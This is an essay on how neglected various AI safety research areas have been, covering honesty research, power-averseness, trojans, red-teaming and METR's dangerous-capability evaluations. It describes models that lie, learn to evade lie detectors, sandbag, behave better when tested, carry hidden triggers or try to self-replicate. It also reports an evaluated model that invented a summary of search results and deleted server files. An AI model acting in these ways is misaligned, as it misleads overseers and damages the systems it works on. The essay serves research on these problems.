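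Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of research was holding regulation back. Medical regulators already require a paper trail for every step of development, audit it, and can keep a product off the market. Holtman saw no technical reason why governments couldn't do the same for powerful AI. Events have partly supported this. According to Stanford HAI, the EU passed its AI Act in June 2024 and placed most of the obligations on developers of high-risk systems. At the time, interpretability researchers could explain only small parts of a large model. Regulators may still need better tools to enforce such laws. But if Holtman is right, accountability research could stay small because laws and inspectors matter more, and its high neglect score would be a weaker reason to work on it.

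### Areas missing from the table

Critch included only areas in which groups were already publishing results. He left out intent alignment, which aims to make an AI try to do what its user wants, because he thought there was too little technical writing on it to assess. Holtman pointed out that corrigibility, research on systems that let people correct them or shut them down, was missing too. Holtman ranked it higher because it had no low-tech substitute. The table also has no row for scalable oversight or AI control.

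The most important omission is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm. Critch came close to describing the need for such tests in his section on accountability. He warned that a company could privately develop an algorithm far more powerful than the rest of society was ready for, and that no public rule covered how the company should handle it. Enforcing such a rule would first require measuring how powerful the algorithm was. Hardly anyone was doing that in 2020, so by Critch's own criterion the work was too neglected to get a score.

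## The ratings of Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside in 2022

In June 2022, nineteen months after Critch published his table, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) rated twelve areas of safety research in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, an EA Forum post for readers worried about existential risk ("X-risk"). Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, had already written an academic paper with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt on many of the same problems.

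Hendrycks and Woodside gave each area one to three dots for importance, neglect and tractability, with a short reason for each rating. More dots for neglect meant a more neglected area. The list includes only areas where researchers could run experiments and could make progress without also making AI more capable in general.

| Area | What researchers study | Neglect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
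| Power-averseness | How to stop an AI gaining more power than it needs | 3 | "just a handful of people" |
| Honest AI | How to make a model assert only what it believes | 3 | A new area, though easy to sell to machine-learning researchers |
| Moral decision-making | How to make a model understand ethics and act on it | 3 | A handful of people |
| Automated moral philosophy | How AI could do original work in ethics | 3 | "No one is working on this" |
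| Cooperative AI | How AIs can cooperate with people and one another | 3 | Few researchers |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | How to detect intrusions and malicious software | 3 | Security researchers lack computing power |
| Machine learning for better judgment | How forecasting tools could help political leaders | 3 | Few people care about expert forecasting, let alone automating it |
| Anomaly detection | How to notice unfamiliar or unexpected events | 2 | Many researchers, but far fewer citations than adversarial robustness |
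| Trojans | How to find misbehaviour that only a secret trigger sets off | 2 | A five-year-old field that few people linked to safety |
| Adversarial robustness | How to withstand inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes | 1 | Numerous researchers, though they neglect some parts |
| Interpretable uncertainty | How a model can report its confidence accurately | 1 | Perhaps three times as many people as anomaly detection |
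| Transparency | How to make a model's workings understandable | 1 | A large community with many funders |

### What the dots counted

The ratings vary more for neglect than for importance or tractability. Nine of the twelve areas got three dots for importance and the rest got two, while eight got two dots for tractability. Honest AI and adversarial robustness, for example, have the same ratings for importance and tractability and differ only in neglect.

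Woodside and Hendrycks mostly justified these ratings by the number of people working in an area, which is a measure of absolute neglect. They counted people across all of machine learning, not just the few hundred in AI safety. Hendrycks had explained why in the Alignment Newsletter, where he wrote that the problems needed thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine-learning community should work on safety. By that standard, even an area rated one dot could have far too few people, because the rating meant only that it was crowded compared with the others on the list.

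The scale is coarse. Interpretable uncertainty, with one dot, has about three times as many researchers as anomaly detection, with two, but three dots cover everything from cooperative AI, with a few researchers, to automated moral philosophy, with none. The evidence for anomaly detection was that its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. A single popular paper is a poor guide to how many people work in a field. The reason given for cyberdefence, a lack of computing power, is unrelated to headcount because it can hold back a large field as easily as a small one.

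Hendrycks and Woodside were themselves working on power-averseness and automated forecasting. This put them in a good position to know how few other researchers worked on these areas, but it also gave them a reason to want more.

According to the count in McAleese's update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the field roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so an area counts as filled only if it clearly more than doubled. The best later figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), though its entries rarely match the 2022 areas exactly.

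| Area in 2022 | Closest entries in 2025 | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest AI | Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 |
| | Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 |
| | Tests of deception | 30–80 |
| | Tests of scheming | 30–60 |
| Power-averseness | Theory of power-seeking and similar behaviour | 1–10 |
| Moral decision-making | Model values and preferences | 30 |
| | Model constitutions; character training | no estimate |
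| Automated moral philosophy | none | |
| Cooperative AI | Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| | Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Trojans | Defence against data poisoning | 5–20 |
| Adversarial robustness | Red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) | 100+ |
| | Safeguards that run alongside a model | 100+ |
| Transparency | Reverse engineering | 100–200 |

The review has no separate entry for anomaly detection or for interpretable uncertainty. It also leaves out automated cybersecurity and strategy, so it can't be used to check the ratings for cyberdefence and political judgment.

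### Honest AI filled, as they expected

Woodside and Hendrycks defined honesty narrowly, as a match between what a model asserts and what it believes. A model that repeats a wrong drug dose from its training data, believing it to be correct, is honest but not truthful. Making models truthful requires making them better informed, which also makes them more capable, whereas making them honest does not. If researchers could check for honesty, they could ask a model about its plans and catch it lying before it could carry them out.

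In 2022 researchers were showing that models could lie, and a paper then in preparation had found that a model's activations for true and false statements form separate clusters. To build a simple lie detector from these clusters, a researcher gives the model many statements known to be true or false and computes its average activations for the true ones, μ_T, and the false ones, μ_F. A new statement with activations a gets the score (μ_T − μ_F)·(a − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score puts the statement on the "true" side. If the model asserts something with a clearly negative score, it may be lying.

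But the two groups may differ in some other way. If the true statements were also more familiar, the detector might be measuring familiarity. The title of one of the critiques Arb Research lists is a question about whether a lie detector is "really just a lie detector".

Woodside and Hendrycks expected the neglect of honest AI to "probably decrease soon", because machine-learning researchers readily see the value of a model whose outputs match what it believes. There was little sign of this at first. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates 1 to 10 FTEs for indirect ways of monitoring deception, including lie classifiers. It also lists Cadenza, a group of three self-funded or volunteer researchers who were developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internals. A year later, the estimate for lie and deception detectors alone was 10 to 50 FTEs.

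The four honesty entries in the table can't be added up, because they overlap. For example, *Liars' Bench*, a set of tests for lie detectors, appears under both detectors and tests of deception. But even if everyone in the smaller groups also belonged to the largest, at least 30 people were working on honesty in 2025. If the area's share of the field had stayed the same, about 15 people would have been working on it in 2022, which is unlikely for a new area whose first results were still unpublished. Honest AI's share of the field has therefore almost certainly grown, and the prediction was right.

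It is less clear when this happened, because Arb Research searched more thoroughly in 2025 than in earlier years, and the 2024 edition listed several demonstrations of deception under its general entry for evaluations. Someone who entered the area in mid-2022 probably had about two years before it became busy, which is long enough to become known in it but shorter than most doctorates.

Work has continued in 2026, including on the use of lie detectors during training. A model penalised for the lies a detector catches may learn to tell the ones it misses. In tests on two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, undetected deception fell as the models got larger, provided that the detector's training data covered the material used in the later training. That condition is hard to meet, since a developer may not know in advance what a model will lie about.

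The non-profit FAR.AI has held a workshop on the subject. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, one group proposed around 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors and then voted on which would be most informative. Another discussion ended with a proposal to train models specifically to fool monitors, and to report which attacks a monitor withstands instead of a pass or fail.

More researchers now work on honesty, but the main criticism remains. In 2022, critics said that experiments goaded models into lying in contrived situations and that the tools were fragile. In 2025, Arb Research listed nearly the same complaint, that the scenarios are "artificial and contrived", as a central criticism of deception tests. Research on the lies models tell unprompted in ordinary use may still be neglected, even though honesty research as a whole is not.

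### Power-averseness stayed small

An AI with almost any goal can pursue it better with more money, access or influence, so it has some reason to acquire them. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted models that would avoid taking more power than a task requires. One of their ideas was for a second model to predict how much power a task needs. A developer could then penalize the first model for any excess, as in the older work on side effects.

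The agent's reward might be R − λ·max(0, P − P₀), where R is the reward for the task, P is the power the agent acquires, P₀ is the power it is predicted to need, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent compiling a sales report needs to read one database. If it also obtains administrator rights in case they prove useful, P exceeds P₀ and it loses reward. P is hard to measure because nobody has an agreed way to put a password, a sum of money and influence over a colleague on one scale.

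Arb Research has no entry for power-averseness. The nearest one, with 1 to 10 FTEs, covers formal models of how powerful AIs will behave, and much of it concerns whether an agent would let people switch it off. One paper there proposes that an AI should aim to increase a measure of long-term *human* power. A larger group, with 10 to 20 FTEs, tests for related behaviour, such as whether models can copy themselves to new computers. These tests can show that a model is able to gain power, but they don't reduce its inclination to do so.

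In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside more or less explain why so few people worked on power-averseness. They ask what military would want an AI that limits its own power, and accept that such a model would be worth less commercially. They also expect general progress to make the problem worse, since seeking power becomes a better strategy as an AI gets more competent. There was demand for honest AI, because almost anyone who uses a model would like to know when it is lying, but there was none for power-averseness. Its rating of three dots would still be right today.

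The area was not necessarily a good choice for a newcomer. Critics replied that the drive for power is too useful to train away, and the few people who have worked on the problem since have not shown whether the critics are right.

### Companies took up ethics in their own way

Moral decision-making also had only a few researchers in 2022, but the work later changed form. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted models to understand lasting moral considerations such as wellbeing, impartiality and special obligations. They contrasted this with training on users' preferences. Part of their reason was that people prefer smarter models, so training on preferences also makes models smarter.

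They suggested an "artificial conscience" that could examine an agent's possible actions and block the suspect ones. Their more ambitious idea was an automated moral parliament, in which components representing different ethical views would judge each decision together. In a simple version, a theory that seemed 40% likely to be right would get 40 of 100 votes, too few to pass an action that every other theory condemned. Components could also refer uncertain cases to people. To get around such a parliament, an agent would have to exploit flaws in several moral theories at once.

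Arb Research doesn't list the moral parliament as an agenda, but it estimates that 30 FTEs, including Hendrycks, work on model values. If "a handful" meant five people, the number grew sixfold while the field doubled. This comparison is rough, and much of the newer work measures values that models have already picked up in training. One paper, for example, examines whether language models reason about right and wrong in terms of consequences or duties.

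The companies do most of the implementing. They write a constitution or specification, a plain-language document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. They also shape the model's character, for example by making it more honest or less prone to flattery. Arb Research added entries for both in its 2025 edition, listing 11 papers and posts on constitutions and 13 on character. Anthropic and OpenAI are the main funders of the work on constitutions.

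Whether moral decision-making is still neglected depends on whether writing constitutions for models counts as work on it. In one sense constitutions are what Woodside and Hendrycks asked for, since they give a model explicit standards instead of leaving it to infer them from ratings. But a company can tell its model not to deceive people without deciding which moral theory explains why deception is wrong. If moral decision-making means building ethical theory into a model, probably few people work on it even now. If it means getting a model to behave well by a written standard, every large developer needs it, and it stopped being neglected within about three years.

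Nobody was working on automated moral philosophy in 2022, and it had no entry in 2025. Woodside and Hendrycks had predicted that it would likely stay neglected compared with general methods of reasoning and truth-seeking. They worried that powerful AI might lock in today's values before anyone had found the mistakes in them. An AI that could point out inconsistencies in ethical arguments might help people correct some of those mistakes in time.

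Hendrycks and Woodside themselves list the objection that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be good at philosophy anyway. Developers have since made models much better at reasoning in general, and if that skill carries over to ethics, the lack of work in this area did little harm. The review's search also covered mainly papers and posts about AI alignment, so it may have missed experiments with language models by philosophers, who could easily publish elsewhere.

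### Trojans and attacks on language models

A model with a trojan behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write secure programs for everyone except the customers of one bank. Woodside and Hendrycks valued trojan research mainly as practice for catching an AI that hides its intentions until it can act on them. They gave the area two dots because many people studied it but few of them were thinking about catastrophic risk, which left room for safety researchers to redirect it.

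Safety researchers have studied hidden behaviour in models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, on hidden behaviour that developers fail to train away, and a follow-up on detecting such models with simple probes. Work on defence is still limited. The 2025 estimate for keeping malicious examples out of training data is 5 to 20 full-time equivalents, with three papers.

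One paper that Arb Research lists suggests this is too few. It found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned examples however large the model is. If that number still works when the training data is ten times as large, the attacker has to control only a tenth as large a share of the data, so developers can't rely on volume to dilute the poison. The area was therefore moderately neglected in 2022, as the rating implied, and research on defenses probably still is.

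Hendrycks and Woodside also gave anomaly detection two dots, and noted that researchers had paid less attention to text than to images. The 2024 review estimates that 1 to 10 FTEs worked on a version for language models, in which researchers learn what a model's internal activity normally looks like and flag departures from it. By 2025 this version no longer had its own entry.

The rating for adversarial robustness was the most detailed. Attackers can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture in ways a person would barely notice. Many academics studied this, so the area got one dot. But Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that hardly anyone studied it in large models, because academics couldn't afford the computing power. They also thought researchers neglected long-term threats, in which the defender doesn't know the attack beforehand and the attacker has a large budget.

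Hendrycks and Woodside were right that the robustness of large models was neglected, but the gap closed quickly. Once companies were selling chatbots to the public, users looked for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The estimate for red-teaming rose from 10–50 FTEs in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while the field grew far more slowly. The 2025 entry has 57 papers and posts, the most in the review. Some concern deception rather than attacks by users, and the more thorough search accounts for part of the rise, but the robustness of language models is plainly no longer neglected.

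A newcomer could still have taken the wrong lesson from the post. It defended studying images because attacks on them were stronger and so gave a better idea of what powerful attackers might do. Critics had pointed out that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text, and most of the later demand was for text.

Long-term threats have had more mixed attention. Anthropic tested one set of safeguards against thousands of hours of attempts to break it, which comes close to testing it against an unknown attack with a large budget. Woodside and Hendrycks also had in mind attackers that are AIs. If one AI scores another's behaviour as a stand-in for human values, the second may find actions that score well but that people would hate. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 70 full-time equivalents work on the safety of reinforcement learning, which includes this problem. One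 paper in that area shows that a learned reward can fit its training data closely and still lead to bad behaviour once an AI optimises for it. Arb's estimate is higher than "neglected" suggests, though far fewer people work in this area than on jailbreaks.

### Two headcounts for interpretability

Woodside and Hendrycks gave transparency one dot because it was "highly funded by numerous stakeholders" and had a large community. Less than a year earlier, Olah had described his own approach to the same problem as a niche with few people in it. Both descriptions were right because they covered different groups. Olah was counting the people who traced circuits, while Woodside and Hendrycks were counting everyone who tried to explain what machine-learning models do, including recipients of several tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American military's research agency.

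How neglected an area looks depends heavily on which researchers count as working in it. Suppose 1,000 people were trying to explain models in 2022 and 30 of them were tracing circuits. Under the logarithmic rule, other things equal, a newcomer would expect to do about 33 times as much good by the narrow count as by the broad one, for the same work.

A newcomer could reasonably choose a problem by asking whether the other 970 people would solve it. Woodside and Hendrycks thought that nearly all work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model's answer, was bad. Researchers who produce bad explanations leave the good problems unsolved, so the number of them is a weak reason to stay away, though it may be a sign that the problem is hard. Transparency also got only one dot for tractability, because research on it had repeatedly fallen short of its goals.

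One of those missed goals was to find special functionality that another person had planted in a model. Teams at Anthropic have since done this in their auditing game, some with interpretability tools. The low tractability rating was fair in 2022 but would be too harsh now.

A newcomer who relied on the broad count would have chosen another area. The post mentions the argument that anyone worried about deception or trojans should work on detecting them directly. A newcomer who relied on the narrow count would have chosen circuits and had a year or two before the area became crowded. Judged by the size of the area alone, the first choice would have been slightly better, because honesty research seems to have filled up later.

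By 2025 the two areas overlapped. Arb Research files both lie detectors and latent knowledge under interpretability, and lists Nanda among the researchers on lie detection. Many of the methods for catching a lying model look for patterns in its activations, which interpretability researchers had spent years learning to do. A newcomer who ignored the one-dot rating and studied interpretability would have learned skills needed in the three-dot area.

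Cooperative AI raises the same problem in reverse. Woodside and Hendrycks had written that the area had few researchers. A reader of the post pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, and asked whether any of this counted. The two were looking for something narrower, much as Critch had been. Work that makes agents better at games can make them more capable in general, and skill at coordinating can also help AIs collude against people. Woodside and Hendrycks preferred to give agents dispositions such as helping strangers, which are of little use for collusion.

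The area was never neglected by the reader's definition, but it is still small by the narrow one. Arb Research estimates 10 FTEs for theory and 10 to 15 for tools, and the total could be well under 25 because many of the same names appear in both entries.

Woodside and Hendrycks therefore defined transparency broadly and cooperative AI narrowly in the same list. They might well have given transparency three dots if they had counted only research that aimed to catch deceptive models, and they would have given cooperative AI one dot if they had counted every paper on agents that learn together. A student comparing the two ratings in 2022 would have concluded that cooperative AI was much more neglected, when most of the difference came from these definitions.

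## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, from 2022

Neither Critch's table nor the twelve areas that Hendrycks and Woodside rated in June 2022 included dangerous-capability evaluation. That year a team of about five people at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) was already running such evaluations and asking for help. By 2025 about a hundred people worked at three organisations that specialise in them, and the AI companies had their own testers. Much of this growth came from governments, which had shown little interest in most other alignment research.

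### From a threat to a test

Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team, explained its method in an early 2023 conference talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. An evaluator starts with a *threat model*, a plausible account of how a particular AI could cause a catastrophe, and works out which capabilities the AI would need. If tests show that the AI lacks one of them, the evaluator can rule out that account.

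Barnes's team focused on a step that many threat models share, in which an AI copies itself, acquires money and becomes hard to shut down, perhaps after someone has stolen its files. The threshold was whether anyone could get a model to do this in the real world, including by fine-tuning it (training it further for the purpose).

A language model only produces text, so the team wrote a small program, called a scaffold, that let it act. The model could use the scaffold to run commands on a server, reason in writing and hand a subtask to a new copy of itself. The tasks were parts of the larger feat, such as writing a convincing scam message, or renting a server and starting a copy there. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*. A test means little without it, because a thief who had the model's files would also look for good tools and prompts.

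In one task, text-davinci-003, then among OpenAI's most capable public models, had to change its own scaffold to show how much room it had left for text. It sensibly delegated finding the relevant lines to a copy of itself. The copy searched the file, got a blank result and confirmed that it was blank, but then reported matches and returned an invented summary. On other occasions the model deleted all the files on the server it was using. Barnes thought fine-tuning alone would not fix so many problems and concluded that the model was well below the threshold.

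The team also corrected some mistakes by hand to find out how far the model was from finishing a task unaided. A model that finishes after three small corrections may have a successor that needs none, whereas one that then runs into five new problems is further away. People also had to simulate the outside world's responses, since the team couldn't let a model defraud anyone. All this manual work made the tests slow, expensive and partly subjective. Barnes thought the expense was reasonable, because a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could spend a few percent of that on checking it. She worried more about the subjectivity, because a safety standard shouldn't depend on whether the auditor likes the company.

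The team took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2023, and its best-known measure relies less on such judgments. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To get the human baseline, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that can be written as

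p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how staff run the test. They try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check the results for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks.

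For OpenAI's GPT-5, the horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Before GPT-5's release, METR also used an AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was not hiding its abilities. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

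METR's measure replaces judgment about whether a model succeeded, but someone still has to argue for the task length at which a model becomes dangerous. A horizon of two hours, for example, doesn't establish whether a model could keep itself running on rented servers while people tried to stop it.

### What Barnes asked for

In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Beth, 2022), Barnes wanted three to ten new contractors to join a team of three or four contractors and interns. The new contractors would play the environment, as in a text-based game, while a model tried to gain money and copy itself. On 9 September she was still looking for contractors and also advertised for a researcher and a web engineer.

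In the 2023 talk Barnes said the team had received few applications, apparently because people assumed it already had enough good candidates, which helped keep the area short of people. She also wanted others to study threats her team had no capacity for, such as a model that can't act on its own but could still help someone build a biological weapon, or one that pushes millions of users' opinions in the same direction.

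Barnes said that most other groups testing models for danger built cheap, automatic benchmarks to track early signs of dangerous abilities across many models, while her team spent months finding out whether a particular model was an existential risk. She described this narrower work as neglected in absolute terms, and also in relative terms, because she wanted many more groups covering different threats. She did not predict that the area would stay small. That mattered less for a contractor answering the advertisement, who could start work long before the area became crowded, than it would have for a doctoral student choosing a topic.

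### From five people to a hundred

| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Barnes and 3–4 contractors and interns | Barnes |
| 2023 | 13 FTEs at ARC, about 50 elsewhere | Gavin Leech and colleagues |
| 2024 | 100+ FTEs | *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* |
| September 2025 | 100 FTEs: UK AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 | McAleese |

The table exaggerates the early growth because its first row covers only Barnes's team, while the estimate for 2023 includes people at Google DeepMind and universities who may have been doing similar work a year earlier. McAleese's figure is too low because he puts each AI company in a single category other than evaluations, which leaves out the companies' own testers.

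Even so, the area is clearly less neglected than it was in 2022. McAleese's 100 FTEs are 16% of his total for technical AI safety in 2025. The same share of the 300 people he counted in 2022 would have been nearly 50 specialists in these tests, but none of the three organisations in the last row existed as a separate body that year. Most of the increase probably came by the end of 2023, little more than a year after Barnes's advertisements.

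There is no count of the whole area for 2026. In late 2026 METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, so it has probably grown a little since McAleese counted 31. Its funding has grown much more. In August it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. In 2023 Leech and colleagues estimated the entire area's resources at roughly $20 million, excluding the new government efforts. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because commitments can cover several years. If METR spends the money on staff, though, its headcount should rise quickly.

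### Why governments paid for it

Governments were the largest cause of the growth. Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and the British one accounts for half of McAleese's figure of 100 FTEs. Excluding it, evaluation organisations make up about 9% of the remaining field. The British institute also helps fund METR, which has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI.

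A government can pay for tests of AI models before it has settled how to align them. Ministers who want to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon have good reason not to rely entirely on the company selling it, and they can hire testers without first passing a law. Researchers on agent foundations had nothing as useful to offer officials.

Evaluators also encouraged this interest. Leech and colleagues observed in 2023 that much of the evaluators' work was producing measures that politicians could understand, and shocking case studies, to prepare the ground for regulation. They thought this might be the most valuable work in the very short term, but they left it out of their list of technical research, so their count of 63 FTEs may miss some of it.

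Companies added to the demand when they promised to match their safeguards to their models' abilities. METR, which helped design this approach, says that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. A company that promises to tighten security before it deploys any model that could copy itself to another computer has to test every major new model for that ability, and test again whenever it finds a better way of eliciting it. Unlike the commercial demand that Critch relied on, this demand doesn't depend on the work making the product sell better.

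Laws came too late to explain most of the early growth. The European Union passed its AI Act in June 2024, when more than 60 people already worked in the area. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Such laws matter more for future demand. If auditors must recruit from the few people who know how to test these models, the area could be short of staff again in 2028, even if it looks crowded now.

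### Whether anyone foresaw the demand

Barnes came closest, proposing in her talk to write good standards before policymakers became heavily involved, persuade some friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them mandatory. She thought officials would be glad to use finished standards because they wouldn't have to write their own. She also expected the risks to become harder to dismiss as they became more concrete.

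Companies did adopt policies built on her team's idea, and some governments later passed laws on testing and safety. But Barnes was describing a plan as well as making a prediction, and her team helped carry it out. She was unsure it would work, and said she expected to have some idea within a year or so. She said governments might impose a standard, but did not mention that they might employ large teams of testers themselves.

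In 2020, Critch had the more general idea that political pressure would draw researchers into an area, but he applied it to fairness and accountability, which were already on his list. A forecaster who combined his reasoning with Barnes's account of what a standard would need to measure could have predicted that evaluations would grow, though probably not how quickly.

### Models outgrow the tests

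The area is no longer neglected, but evaluators have struggled to keep up with the models. Most tasks in METR's main set took people eight hours or less. By February 2026 the best models could do almost all the tasks in even an expanded set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Tests give little information about how capable a model is when few of the tasks are too hard for it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but in March she thought this was much too low.

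METR's November update used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is close to the forecast Cotra had given up on. The task sets differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows how hard it was to tell in March whether her forecast was wrong.

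At that rate of growth, a new test is soon outdated. If its hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model's horizon, models will reach that length after two doublings, or about seven months. The replacement tasks also cost more, because a 40-hour task takes a contractor a full working week and METR needs several people to attempt it for a good baseline. A constant number of evaluators would therefore find it harder each year to provide evidence of the same quality.

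The statistics also need work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond that range, difficulty increased with task length in the way METR's curve assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

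METR also found a mistake in its own calculations. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The human baselines are another source of error, because METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for forecasting progress, but a company that promises to act when a model reaches a certain threshold needs to know the level of the horizon, which is less certain than the doubling time.

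METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, as METR acknowledges. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with what OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over from an employee. It is weaker evidence against METR's test itself, since the largest gaps involve extrapolations beyond what METR measured.

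Tasks that require judgment are especially hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to grade. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to borderline above it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tasks matter for safety because one common threat model is an AI that can take over AI research, including deciding which experiments are worth doing.

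Experiments on people have become less reliable for a different reason. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, assigning some of their tasks to be done with AI and some without. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to make much faster, so the follow-up probably understated the benefit.

### What models tend to do

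In 2023 Barnes said that her team's argument that current models were safe didn't rely on alignment. The team was confident only because the models couldn't replicate themselves, whether or not they would have tried to. She expected that a model would one day be capable of something dangerous, and that evaluators would then have to show that the model wouldn't do it.

Showing that a model rarely does something requires a different kind of test from showing that it can, because it takes many observations rather than one success. Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing the action (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). If people then have a million conversations with the model, it will take the action about 100 times.

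That calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Models often recognise tests and behave better in them, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In February 2026 METR was still exploring how to evaluate what models tend to do. It was considering more realistic simulations, probes that detect when a model is thinking about being tested, and ways for companies to investigate worrying behaviour in real use. It wasn't sure that simulations could be made realistic enough.

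A related problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability. Barnes suggested fine-tuning the model on the task, arguing that only an extremely capable model could keep its performance low while training pushed it up. Fine-tuning helps evaluators find hidden abilities, but not predict what a model will choose to do with them.

A fair amount of work has been published. For 2025, Arb Research lists 34 papers and posts on general capability tests, 13 on autonomy, 6 on weapons and 3 on self-replication. It also lists 13 on deception, 7 on scheming, 9 on sandbagging and 20 on other behaviour such as flattery and resistance to shutdown. The field is short of tests that would still be convincing if the model knew about them, and another paper on a contrived scenario would do little to change that. Self-replication, which Barnes's team started with, has the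 fewest papers on the list, although the tests of autonomy cover some of the same skills.

### Who gets to look inside the companies

AI companies hold some of the most useful evidence, and few outsiders can see it. In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require METR to remove sensitive information from its findings.

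METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers therefore often can't check the evidence behind those conclusions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

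Staff are also scarce for this kind of work. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If all five companies took in six METR staff at once, METR would need 30 people, more than all the technical staff it lists. As of May 2026, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it attributes its incomplete coverage to limited capacity.

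METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models for its research. A company could presumably withdraw that access if it disliked the results. Audits required by law would make outside evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill, if the law also gave them access to the evidence they need.

### Whether the area now has too many people

Some researchers doubt that so much testing is worthwhile. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* described evaluations as arguably not safety work in themselves, and listed the alignment problems they might help to solve as "none; a barometer for risk". A company can run every test, publish the scores and release the model anyway. By the logarithmic rule, one more evaluator also adds far less now than in 2022.

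Testing may also do some harm. Barnes worried that evaluators would draw attention to dangerous abilities, or develop scaffolds that made models better at using them. She also thought people might compete to raise a score meant to measure danger. To reduce these risks, her team planned to keep new techniques private by default and have an outside board review its work. METR's time-horizon chart has since become one of the most widely followed measures of AI progress, so at least the concern about attention was reasonable.

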